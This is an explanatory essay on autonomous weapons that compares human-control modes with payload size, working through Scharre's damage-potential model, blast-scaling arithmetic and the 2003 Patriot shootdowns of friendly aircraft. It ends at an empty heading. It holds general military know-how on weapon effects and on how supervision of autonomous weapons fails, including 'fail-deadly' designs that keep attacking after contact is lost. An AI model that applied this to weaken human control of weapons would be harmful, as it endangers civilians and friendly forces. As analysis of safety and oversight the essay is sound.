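# Human control and payload as sources of danger in autonomous weapons

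## What is meant by human control and by payload

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have automated parts of an attack since the Second World War, when Germany fielded the Zaunkönig, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. By 2015 at least 30 countries had or were developing defences that can shoot down incoming rockets and missiles without a human order for each shot, according to Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately.

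Nearly all the writing on autonomous weapons concerns how much of the selection and attack of specific targets people should keep for themselves. But weapons also differ in how much they destroy. Suppose a pilot drops a 900-kilogram bomb on a building that an officer has picked, and a small drone carrying as much explosive as a hand grenade finds its own target somewhere in a town. People control the bomb's target closely and the drone's hardly at all. But the bomb can bring down the building and kill people in the street outside, while the drone may kill one or two. Which is more dangerous depends on what "dangerous" means and how much weight human control deserves relative to destructive power.

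### Three kinds of control

Weapons fall into three groups according to what a person does while the weapon selects and attacks.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved, an arrangement specialists call "human in the loop". For example, an aircrew fires the American HARM missile at a particular enemy radar, and the missile homes in on that radar. Many guided missiles are "fire and forget", meaning nobody can call them back after launch. Scharre and Horowitz still class them as semi-autonomous because a person chose their targets.

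A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it ("human on the loop"). The Patriot air-defence system has such a mode, in which it fires at incoming threats that meet criteria people programmed in advance, because a crew that had to approve every shot would be too slow against a barrage. Operators may not prevent the first wrong shot, but they can prevent later ones, and because they sit close to the machine, they can disable it by hand if the software fails.

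With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can step in during the task ("human out of the loop"). The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. Loitering munitions are single-use weapons that stay in the air over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. The Harpy searches for radars, so whoever launches it knows what sort of object it will hit but not which one.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American policy, puts supervised and fully autonomous weapons in one category. Its definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive also provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so the labels often describe how a crew has set a weapon rather than the weapon itself.

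American policy is changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Separately, in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. The revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a step from "in the loop" to "on the loop". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, also includes a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a future and the official was describing present practice.

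### When a person can exercise control

The loop vocabulary can make control sound like a single switch. In practice people have several chances to exercise it.

People can choose the target before any weapon is in the air. They can also approve an attack that a machine has proposed, though they may know less about the target than the word "approve" suggests. In air combat beyond visual range, for example, a computer shows the pilot a radar contact, and the pilot never sees the other aircraft, even in a picture. The pilot decides whether to fire based on altitude, speed, identification signals and the general situation. People can also intervene during an attack. Patriot operators can do this, and the crew controlling a Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile can redirect it in flight over a communications link.

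The remaining chance for human control is before the weapon is used, when people can limit how long it operates, over what area and against what type of target. The American directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

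Such limits can matter more than anything inside the weapon. Scharre and Horowitz compare the HARM with the Harpy, both of which destroy radars. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. A Harpy with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour can fly for at least 2.7 hours. A loitering munition doesn't need a more sophisticated sensor than a guided missile. But a HARM launched without a specific target would run out of fuel and fall, so its crew must have a target in mind, while the Harpy's crew need not.

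Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reduces effective control of an autonomous system to two abilities. The operator must be able to predict what the system will do in its operating environment, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it does something else. A fully autonomous weapon removes the second ability during the task, so control depends entirely on prediction. Tight limits on time, area and target type help because they leave less to predict. An operator has much more control over a Harpy that searches empty sea for one hour than over one with identical software that searches a populated coast for three.

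### Autonomy is not sophistication

People also use "autonomous" to praise a machine's intelligence, which causes much confusion. Scharre and Horowitz separate three things the word can refer to: the relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the task it is given. The three vary independently. Their example is a landmine and a toaster, which are both very simple and run without a human in the loop once somebody has switched them on. The difference in risk comes entirely from the task. A modern air-to-air missile contains far more computing than a mine, but a pilot decides what it should attack.

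It is hard to say whether mines are autonomous weapons. They seem to meet the American definition, but the directive excludes them by name. Scharre and Horowitz also exclude most mines, because they consider them predictable, stationary, and laid in known locations. They concede in a note that this last condition requires accurate records and continued control of the ground. If an army loses its maps or retreats, the condition fails and the mines are left unsupervised, for anyone to set off. Scharre and Horowitz make an exception for the encapsulated torpedo mine, a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. They consider it closer to a loitering munition because the torpedo pursues its target.

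### The dispute over definitions

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, though the Geneva expert group has since included one in its 2026 report. In the United States, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on the pending update, says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

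*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood 2026, draft dated 3 November) sorts the competing definitions into two camps. On what Lundgren and Wood call the standard view, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human input at the time. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all hold versions of this view. On the "demanding" view, the machine must also have some higher capacity. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote in 2017 that an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. It has since adopted less strict wording. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change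 its own internal states to pursue a goal, and may also be able to change the rules it uses to do so.

Lundgren and Wood criticize both camps. The standard view is too broad for most purposes, since it includes landmines, missile interceptors, attack dogs and arguably a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda. It also has a gap that matters for accidents. A weapon that "can" select and attack is one in working order, so on a strict reading, a rule based on this definition would stop applying when the weapon malfunctioned.

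Critics of the demanding view mainly object that it decides in advance whether autonomous weapons should be banned. International law requires states to review new weapons before using them, and a machine that rewrites its own behaviour in the field would be very unlikely to pass. If all autonomous weapons are like that by definition, a ban follows without further debate. The British wording, by contrast, let Britain say it owned no autonomous weapons, because it set the standard for autonomy so high.

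In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz responded to critics who held that a homing missile already "selects" its target because it carries a seeker. If so, they replied, autonomous weapons have existed for about seventy years and the debate over them is needless. Their definition therefore depends on whether a person has decided on the specific target.

Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition of autonomous weapons as machine-based weapons that, "if properly functioning", identify, select and attack targets without human input at the time. Users of the definition can add details as needed, such as the level of autonomy, the functions it covers, whether the targets are people or objects, whether the weapon moves, and whether it operates in swarms. Another optional detail is whether the weapon uses kinetic or explosive force. None of the listed details concerns the amount of force, although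 Lundgren and Wood say the list is open.

A broad definition of autonomous weapons is better for judging danger. A narrow one would exclude the Harpy, the Patriot and the mine, which are the source of nearly everything people have learned from experience about weapons that attack without a human decision on each target.

### Payload and area of effect

Payload is the destructive charge that a weapon delivers. For conventional weapons the measure is the mass of explosive, and for nuclear weapons it is yield, the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. The range is enormous. These are rounded figures for typical weapons:

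| Weapon | Approximate charge or yield | Multiple of a hand grenade |
|---|---|---|
| Hand grenade | 0.2 kg | 1 |
| 155 mm artillery shell | 10 kg | 50 |
| 900 kg aircraft bomb | 400 kg | 2,000 |
| Hiroshima bomb | 15 kilotons (15 million kg) | 75 million |
| Strategic nuclear warhead of 100 kilotons | 100 million kg | 500 million |

Area of effect is the area within which one detonation kills, injures or destroys to a stated degree. The degree has to be stated because harm decreases gradually with distance. A common American hand grenade has a casualty radius of about 15 metres, within which roughly half the people in the open would be hit. Fragments from a 900-kilogram bomb can kill or wound people several hundred metres away. The Hiroshima bomb flattened most buildings within about a kilometre and a half.

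Area grows more slowly than payload. For blast, the radius at which the pressure reaches a given level rises with the cube root of the charge, so the area rises with the charge to the power of two thirds:

$$r \propto W^{1/3}, \qquad A \propto W^{2/3}$$

A thousand times more explosive therefore gives ten times the radius and a hundred times the area. It follows that a thousand one-kilogram charges, spread out so that their circles do not overlap, cover about ten times as much ground as a single charge of one tonne. (Fragments, fire and radioactive fallout follow other rules.)

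Control over the target determines where the area of effect is centred, and payload strongly affects how far it extends. A person who aims a heavy bomb perfectly may still have little control over who is within a hundred metres of the aim point. Better aim can also make a large payload unnecessary. Scharre and Horowitz credit guided weapons with letting air forces strike single buildings, or even single floors, where they once bombed whole cities.

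A weapon's destructive power depends on more than the payload of each detonation. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a bomber could do far more damage than a machine gun after a malfunction or a cyber attack, and both can strike many times. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the amount of harm a failing weapon does before somebody stops it, which depends on how quickly people can correct the failure as well as on the weapon's armament.

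### Four dangers

"Danger" covers at least four different things here, and human control and payload may not matter equally for all of them.

One danger is an accident, or unintended engagement, in which the weapon attacks people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack. Software errors, unforeseen surroundings, hacking and human mistakes can all cause one, and the victims may be on the operators' own side. Scharre's analysis is mainly about this danger, and he treats risk as the probability of losing control together with the consequences.

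Unlawful harm to civilians is a separate matter, because it can happen when every machine works and a person has chosen every target. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to take precautions, and to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. An officer who orders a heavy bomb dropped on a minor target in a crowded street may break these rules while fully controlling the weapon. Outsiders can find it hard to tell an accident from a violation, because the difference depends on what the people behind the strike knew and what they checked. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, according to NDTV.

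Escalation means that an attack starts or widens a war, possibly one that neither government wanted. Scharre lists it among the results of accidents in a crisis. Most of the harm then comes from the other side's response, so the size of the first warhead may be a poor guide to the size of the disaster.

The fourth danger is deliberate mass killing, in which the weapon does exactly what its user wants. Scharre acknowledges that people commit atrocities on purpose, but in his study he assumes that lawful use is possible and examines only safety and reliability. Control over the target offers no protection if the person who has it wants the killing. Payload then matters a great deal, as does the number of weapons that one person or a small group can launch.

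## How warhead size and type of control combine to set the possible damage

Scharre has worked out the relation between control and payload most fully for accidents. His 2016 model starts with the harm from a single wrong attack, which depends on payload, and builds up to the harm a whole fleet could do before anyone stopped it, which also depends on control.

### From one wrong attack to a failing fleet

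Inherent hazard is Scharre's term for the harm a weapon can do if it performs its task wrongly. It depends on what the weapon carries, what sort of target it attacks and where it operates. An autonomous weapon that drops 2,000-pound (900-kilogram) bombs has a greater inherent hazard than one that fires a taser. Scharre illustrates the effect of surroundings with a driverless car, which can do far less harm on a closed track than in a street full of pedestrians. Inherent hazard does not depend on human control, because two identical bombs that fall on the same crowded street do the same harm whether a pilot or a computer chose the street.

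The type of control affects how long a failure continues before someone corrects it. If one attack by a semi-autonomous weapon goes wrong, the crew can withhold approval for the next. The supervisor of a supervised autonomous weapon has to notice the failure, work out what to do and get a command through while the weapon continues to fire. Nobody can correct a fully autonomous weapon until its mission ends.

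Supervision can achieve very little in practice. A steering wheel lets an attentive person stop a slow driverless car, but at highway speed in dense traffic it gives an inattentive person "merely the illusion of control", Scharre writes. An enemy may also end supervision by jamming the radio link. Designers can prepare a weapon for this in three ways. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already authorized. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also shoot back in limited self-defence. A "fail-deadly" weapon keeps looking for new targets, so it becomes fully autonomous when its crew loses contact with it.

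A weapon's damage potential depends on its inherent hazard, the time to correction, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre writes that an intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds (18 tonnes) of ordnance has a much higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. The difference comes from their armament and range, since the type of control is the same. He also thinks autonomous weapons almost certainly have a lower inherent hazard than nuclear weapons.

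The model's last quantity is the number of weapons that share a flaw. Identical weapons run identical software, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them, and an enemy who can hack one can probably hack the rest. Scharre describes the first deployment of American F-22 fighters to the Pacific. When eight of them crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, because testing had not revealed how the software would react. Thousands of soldiers rarely make the same mistake at the same time, so an army that has a person approve each attack has some protection against mass failure. That protection weakens if all those people rely on the same software to identify targets.

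Some of the factors that determine the possible damage may be growing. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, early autonomous weapons were fairly simple and constrained, while newer software allows longer and more open-ended deployments. A longer deployment gives a flaw more time to cause harm, usually over a larger area.

Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon always has a higher damage potential than an "equivalent" semi-autonomous one, meaning one with similar armament that needs a person to approve each attack. He does not claim that every autonomous weapon is more dangerous than every semi-autonomous weapon, and his model would not support that claim.

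### Four weapons that attack radars

To show the effect of control, Scharre compares four weapons that destroy enemy radars. The HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition are real. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base, one semi-autonomous and one fully autonomous. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software. Suppose a flaw in the software makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

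With the HARM, the flaw can do only limited damage. Its seeker is active for only part of the four-and-a-half-minute flight and covers a small area, so the missile can hit a wrong object only if one is in that area during that short period. If it does hit one, the crew can stop firing HARMs.

The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across an object that triggers the flaw. Its crew also makes a less specific decision at launch. They can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is worth the likely harm, whereas a HARM crew can consider that a particular radar stands among houses.

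Scharre says that the Harpy has the greater damage potential even if its warhead is the same size. But both weapons are single-use, so neither can hit more than one wrong target. For a single launch, then, they differ mostly in the probability of finding a wrong target, and less in the consequences.

The consequences of using HARMs and Harpies differ when a force launches several. For example, if a crew launches one weapon every 15 minutes, each HARM lands before the next one leaves, so the crew can learn from a mistake before repeating it. But as many as ten Harpies can be in the air at once, and if one hits a friendly radar, the crew may be unable to recall the others.

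The semi-autonomous drone would search as widely as the Harpy. When it found what looked like a radar, it would send the data to a human controller, perhaps with a picture of the object and its surroundings. The drone would fire a missile like the HARM only after the controller approved the target. Scharre therefore puts its damage potential close to the HARM's. Searching for hours over a large area adds little danger if a person decides on each attack.

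The fully autonomous drone would fire without approval. If its software mistook civilian objects for radars, it could attack one after another until it had no missiles left, whereas a faulty Harpy can make only one wrong attack. Depending on its design, the drone might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles.

The two drones are the easiest to compare because they can have the same missiles, sensor and flaw, and differ only in whether a person approves each shot. The one without approval fires all its missiles, while the semi-autonomous one makes perhaps one wrong attack before its controller stops it, assuming the controller recognizes the mistake. Human approval alone doesn't guarantee that, since the American Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 were also in the loop.

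### The model as a formula

Scharre describes his model in words and gives no equation. The following one is not his, but it shows how the quantities combine:

$$D = H \times \min(M,\ r\,t) \times N$$

Here *D* is the aggregate damage potential and *H* is the harm done by one wrong attack. *M* is the number of attacks each weapon has ammunition for, *r* is the number of attacks it makes per hour, and *t* is the hours between the failure and its correction. *N* is the number of weapons in use that have the flaw.

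The middle term is the number of wrong attacks that each weapon makes. It equals the smaller of *M* and *rt* because a failing weapon continues until somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition. (*rt* should be rounded up to a whole number.) Geographic reach has no symbol of its own, but it tends to increase *r* because a weapon that travels further comes across more objects that it could wrongly attack.

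Payload affects *H*, and the type of control affects *t*. The middle term is about one for a semi-autonomous weapon with an alert crew, and usually *M* for a fully autonomous weapon on a long mission. The limits on duration, area and number of attacks that states now propose for autonomous weapons would also reduce the middle term.

Because the terms multiply, ranking weapons by payload alone or control alone makes little sense. A closely controlled bomb with an enormous charge can have a larger *D* than a fully autonomous weapon with a tiny charge and a single shot.

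The formula also shows that supervision is useless unless the supervisor acts before the ammunition runs out, that is, unless *t* is less than *M/r*. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, describes a weapon that fails this test in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The CBU-105 dispenser steers itself over a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions called skeets, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle. Work points out that the attacks follow within seconds of release, so keeping a person in the loop for each would take 40 operators.

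No single supervisor could stop a meaningful number of skeets in that time. The number of wrong attacks would depend on how many skeets the dispenser carried, and the harm from each attack would depend on the skeet's charge. The human decision that matters is the earlier choice of which group of vehicles to attack. The Pentagon classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person makes that choice. The skeets can still select targets across a large area, since the dispenser can cover about 460 by 150 metres.

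### How blast grows with the charge

The cube-root law of blast limits how much extra harm a larger payload does in one attack. The blast spreads the explosive's energy through a volume of air that grows with the cube of the radius, so producing the same pressure at twice the distance takes eight times as much explosive.

Engineers express this relation as a "scaled distance". *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, an American military handbook, defines it as the distance *R* from the explosion divided by the cube root of the charge weight *W*:

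$$Z = \frac{R}{W^{1/3}}$$

Two explosions produce the same peak pressure at the same value of *Z*. For example, a person 10 metres from a 9-kilogram charge experiences about the same peak pressure as a person 46 metres from a 900-kilogram charge. The larger charge has 100 times the mass, and its radius is greater by the cube root of 100, which is about 4.64. Squaring that gives the ratio of the areas:

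$$\left(\frac{900}{9}\right)^{2/3} = 100^{2/3} \approx 21.5$$

The ratio is the same for any level of pressure, whether it is enough to break windows or to knock down walls.

Doubling the charge thus increases the blast area by only 59 per cent, while doubling the number of wrong attacks doubles it, provided the areas don't overlap. But charge sizes vary far more than the number of attacks does. The Hiroshima bomb had about 1.7 million times the energy of a 9-kilogram charge. By the same law, matching its blast area would take roughly 14,000 separate attacks with 9-kilogram charges. No plausible drone could carry that many, though a very large fleet could.

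The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives three reasons why an explosive weapon may affect a wide area: each munition has a large destructive radius, the delivery is inaccurate, or the weapon delivers many munitions. A large radius means a high *H*, and many munitions mean a high *M* or *N*. Inaccurate delivery is a separate problem, because the weapon can miss even when a person has chosen the right target.

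### Twelve small mistakes and one large one

The figures in this comparison are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon. The results depend on the ratio between the explosive charges, not their absolute sizes. Suppose a pilot drops one bomb with a 900-kilogram charge on the wrong building. Suppose also that a drone carries twelve missiles, each with a 9-kilogram charge, and that when its software fails, it attacks a wrong target every five minutes.

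| Case | Wrong attacks | Total explosive | Blast area (bomb = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bomb | 1 | 900 kg | 1 |
| One semi-autonomous drone, halted after its first mistake | 1 | 9 kg | 0.05 |
| One fully autonomous drone | 12 | 108 kg | 0.56 |
| Ten supervised drones, all halted after ten minutes | 20 | 180 kg | 0.93 |
| Ten fully autonomous drones | 120 | 1,080 kg | 5.6 |

The fully autonomous drone can make only twelve attacks, which together cover little more than half the area of the bomb. One mistake by the person who chose the bomb's target therefore does more damage than twelve by the drone. A single drone would need 22 attacks to cover more area than the bomb.

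Ten drones reverse this result, covering 5.6 times the area the bomb does with only a fifth more explosive. Supervision now has a large effect, because stopping all ten drones after ten minutes, when each has made two attacks, reduces the total area to slightly less than the bomb's. If the supervisor takes an hour, each drone has already fired all twelve missiles, so supervision does not reduce the damage.

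The comparison makes three assumptions that are each false to some degree: blast does all the harm, no two blast areas overlap, and population density is the same everywhere.

*Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas*, a technical report for the ICRC (Cross, Dullum and colleagues, 2016), explains that explosive weapons also do harm through fragments and heat. Blast usually has a fairly short range, though it is often the main cause of damage from large bombs. How far fragments fly depends on the casing as well as the charge, so including them would change the ratio. At the same peak pressure, the blast from a larger charge lasts longer and can do more damage to buildings, so the table somewhat understates the damage from the bomb.

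Overlap between blasts would make the drones less harmful, because twelve missiles fired into the same car park cover much less than twelve times the area that one does.

The least realistic assumption is that people are equally dense around the drone's targets and around the bomb. A drone that mistakes buses for military trucks will hit people every time, while much of the area around a stray bomb may be empty. If people are only 1.8 times as dense around the drone's targets, twelve mistaken drone strikes do as much harm as the one stray bomb. But the bomb may bring down a block of flats that a 9-kilogram charge would only damage.

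### The chance of a wrong attack

Damage potential does not include the chance that a weapon will fail, and much of the value of human control may come from preventing the first mistake. Scharre describes a case from the Kosovo war in April 1999, when the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a weapon by remote control towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The formula counts one wrong attack for a single-use weapon with or without a crew, although in this case the crew prevented that attack.

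A person who stops nine out of ten wrong attacks reduces the expected harm tenfold. Designers would have to make the explosive charge about 32 times smaller to reduce the blast area by the same factor. By this estimate, a good human check reduces expected harm more than a large cut in payload does.

But people also cause errors. An analysis of combat in Afghanistan cited by CNAS found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and that human operators made most of the misidentifications. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control. If so, taking the person out of the loop could make a wrong attack less likely but its possible consequences worse.

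Machines may not be so reliable in war. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably in real conditions. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, draws on the study of industrial disasters in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). In a complex, "tightly coupled" system, a fault in one part immediately affects others and can spread before operators understand what is happening. UNIDIR also doubts that pairing a person with a machine is enough to prevent accidents, because aerospace research has shown that automation can increase operators' workload while leaving them less aware of what the system is doing.

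Even a low error rate can lead to many accidents. Scharre imagines a weapon that has passed its tests with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time it encounters them. In a large campaign, weapons may encounter friendly forces millions of times, and a million encounters at those odds would produce about 100 wrong attacks.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) offers a useful parallel from finance. It estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how much the action can reach. If each step that a system takes without review has a chance *h* of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is:

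$$P = 1 - (1-h)^T$$

For Scharre's weapon, the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters. When *h* is small, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although the finance paper says the probability rises more than proportionally. Even so, long missions over wide areas make a first wrong attack more likely and allow more attacks to follow it.

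Damage potential leaves out probability, but it is still useful because the probability of a rare failure is hard to know. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. By contrast, a commander can look up how much explosive a weapon carries, how many shots it has and how long it can fly. Limits on these quantities cap the damage even if the estimate of reliability is wrong by a factor of a thousand. But the cap does not show which weapon is safer on average. If one weapon could do twice as much damage as another but fails a tenth as often, its expected harm is a fifth of the other's.

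### What the weapon attacks, and where

The type of target can matter more than either payload or control. The American CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine anchored to the deep seabed. Once its crew activated it, it listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. No person approved the attack, and the torpedo could sink a submarine, yet CNAS rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them.

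A quadcopter with a pistol carries no explosive, but if it hunts people in a town, it may be a much greater danger to civilians than a weapon with a warhead that targets only tanks or radars. Scharre considers weapons that target people more hazardous to civilians, all else being equal. He also sees little military use for making such weapons fully autonomous, because attackers on foot, unlike missiles, approach slowly enough for a human to decide whether to fire.

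In the model, inherent hazard (*H*) depends on the target and surroundings as well as the payload, so a heavy charge in a place with nobody to hurt gives a low *H*. Ranking weapons by explosive mass alone would put the CAPTOR far above the quadcopter without accounting for the target or surroundings.

The choice of target type protects civilians only while the weapon recognizes its targets correctly. In Scharre's radar example, the software mistakes civilian objects for radars, so an instruction to attack only radars no longer protects anyone. The CAPTOR mine was safer because it did not depend entirely on its software. Even if it had misidentified some other sound as a submarine, there would have been few civilians at that depth for its torpedo to hit.

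The Pentagon faced this problem on land with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a munition that American designers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 110 kilometres, search about 160 square kilometres and attack only objects that matched a library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service. According to CNAS, defence leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high even with the target library, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack.

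### Better accuracy and smaller warheads

The formula treats payload and control as independent, but automation can reduce the payload an attacker needs. CNAS makes the best case for this by comparing past and present bombing accuracy. Half the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets. To be reasonably sure of a hit, the air force sent as many as 1,000 bombers against one target. Today's guided weapons miss by tens of feet or less on average. An attacker can therefore use fewer weapons with smaller warheads, which reduces the harm to people nearby.

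Under the cube-root law, the charge needed to produce a given pressure at the target grows with the cube of the miss distance, so a weapon that misses by a tenth as much needs only a thousandth of the explosive. Real warheads can't shrink nearly so far, because even a direct hit needs enough explosive to destroy the target. But greater accuracy still allows a smaller warhead, which favours automation.

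According to some research, insisting too much on human control could backfire. If a rule required a person to be able to intervene at every step of an attack, commanders might go back to less precise, unguided weapons. More civilians would then die, even though people would have more control over each step.

This is a good argument against requiring human supervision at every step, but a weaker one for letting machines choose targets. Accuracy comes mainly from automated navigation and homing, and neither requires the weapon to decide what to attack. A person chooses the target of a GPS-guided bomb or a HARM missile, and automation guides the weapon to it. A rule that people must select each target, or each specific group of targets, would allow both weapons, as well as the CBU-105 with its 40 skeets. Accuracy also doesn't help if the software chooses the wrong object.

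Work responds that he expects AI to improve target identification as well as accuracy, so software could prevent some of the human mistakes that killed civilians in Afghanistan. It may well do so, but a person can use the same software as an adviser. Scharre gives the example of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It automatically creates a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, which it tracks better than people can, and a person still confirms each target before the system fires. For most attacks, this combination improves identification while keeping the ability to stop after one mistake. It is harder to use when there is no time for approval or no working radio link.

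Smaller warheads also let a force use more weapons. A 900-kilogram charge covers 4.6 times as much ground if it is divided into 100 charges of 9 kilograms that land well apart. CNAS expects AI to make swarms of small, cheap munitions practical, and some writers discuss very large swarms as possible weapons of mass destruction. Accuracy can therefore lower the harm of each attack while making many more attacks possible. The total danger falls only if people can stop the weapons soon after they begin to attack the wrong targets.

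## When a human in the loop fails to stop a wrong attack

A person's approval prevents a wrong attack only if the person refuses when the machine has made a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the software proposes a wrong target, and *q* the chance that the person approves it anyway. The chance of a wrong attack is then:

$$P = p \times q$$

Even when a rule requires a human in the loop, the probability *q* that the operator approves a wrong attack depends on how the operator makes the decision. An operator with time to think and an independent source of information might refuse nine wrong proposals out of ten, which makes *q* 0.1. If the operator only reads the machine's output off a screen and presses a button, *q* is close to 1, and the operator adds almost no safety even though the weapon is still formally semi-autonomous.

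To keep *q* low, operators need information the machine has not already used, time to consider it, an understanding of how the system fails, and the power to stop the attack. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts human control as effective only when soldiers make the final decision to fire themselves, rather than uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation. Hawley reached this view after investigating why Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one over Kuwait and one over Iraq, during the Iraq war of 2003.

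### The two Patriot shootdowns

In that war the Patriot's task was to intercept ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

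1. The Tornado's identification system (IFF), which answers an electronic challenge with a coded reply, had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The two airmen did not know, because some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit.
2. The Patriot crew had little idea of what else was flying nearby. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.
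3. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad, because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.
4. A symbol on the crew's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an encrypted IFF challenge and got no reply. They could not use the simpler unencrypted mode, which all coalition aircraft also carried, because nobody had loaded its codes.
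5. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, but uses the word to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters. People decided to fire, and they broke no rules. US Central Command also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

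The crew had full power to stop the attack but lacked the other things an effective check requires. They relied on the symbol and the missing IFF reply, the same evidence the computer had used, so their approval added little independent judgment. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second shootdown came on 2 April. Two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. Hawley writes that a Patriot system classified one of them as a ballistic missile and that the battery shot it down. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* names the pilot, who died, as Lieutenant Nathan White.

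Accounts differ on how the battery fired. In one widely repeated version, its launchers were in automatic-fire mode, so no one had to approve the shot. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*, however, an operator fired two missiles after the system misidentified the aircraft. The military blog Trench Art reports in *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* that commanders afterwards barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, which is consistent with the first version but doesn't prove it.

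If the launchers were in automatic mode, the battery was operating as a supervised autonomous weapon, and the crew failed to intervene. If an operator fired, it was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the operator approved a wrong target, as in the Tornado case. The legal category differs, but in both cases a crew was present and failed to correct the computer's mistake.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

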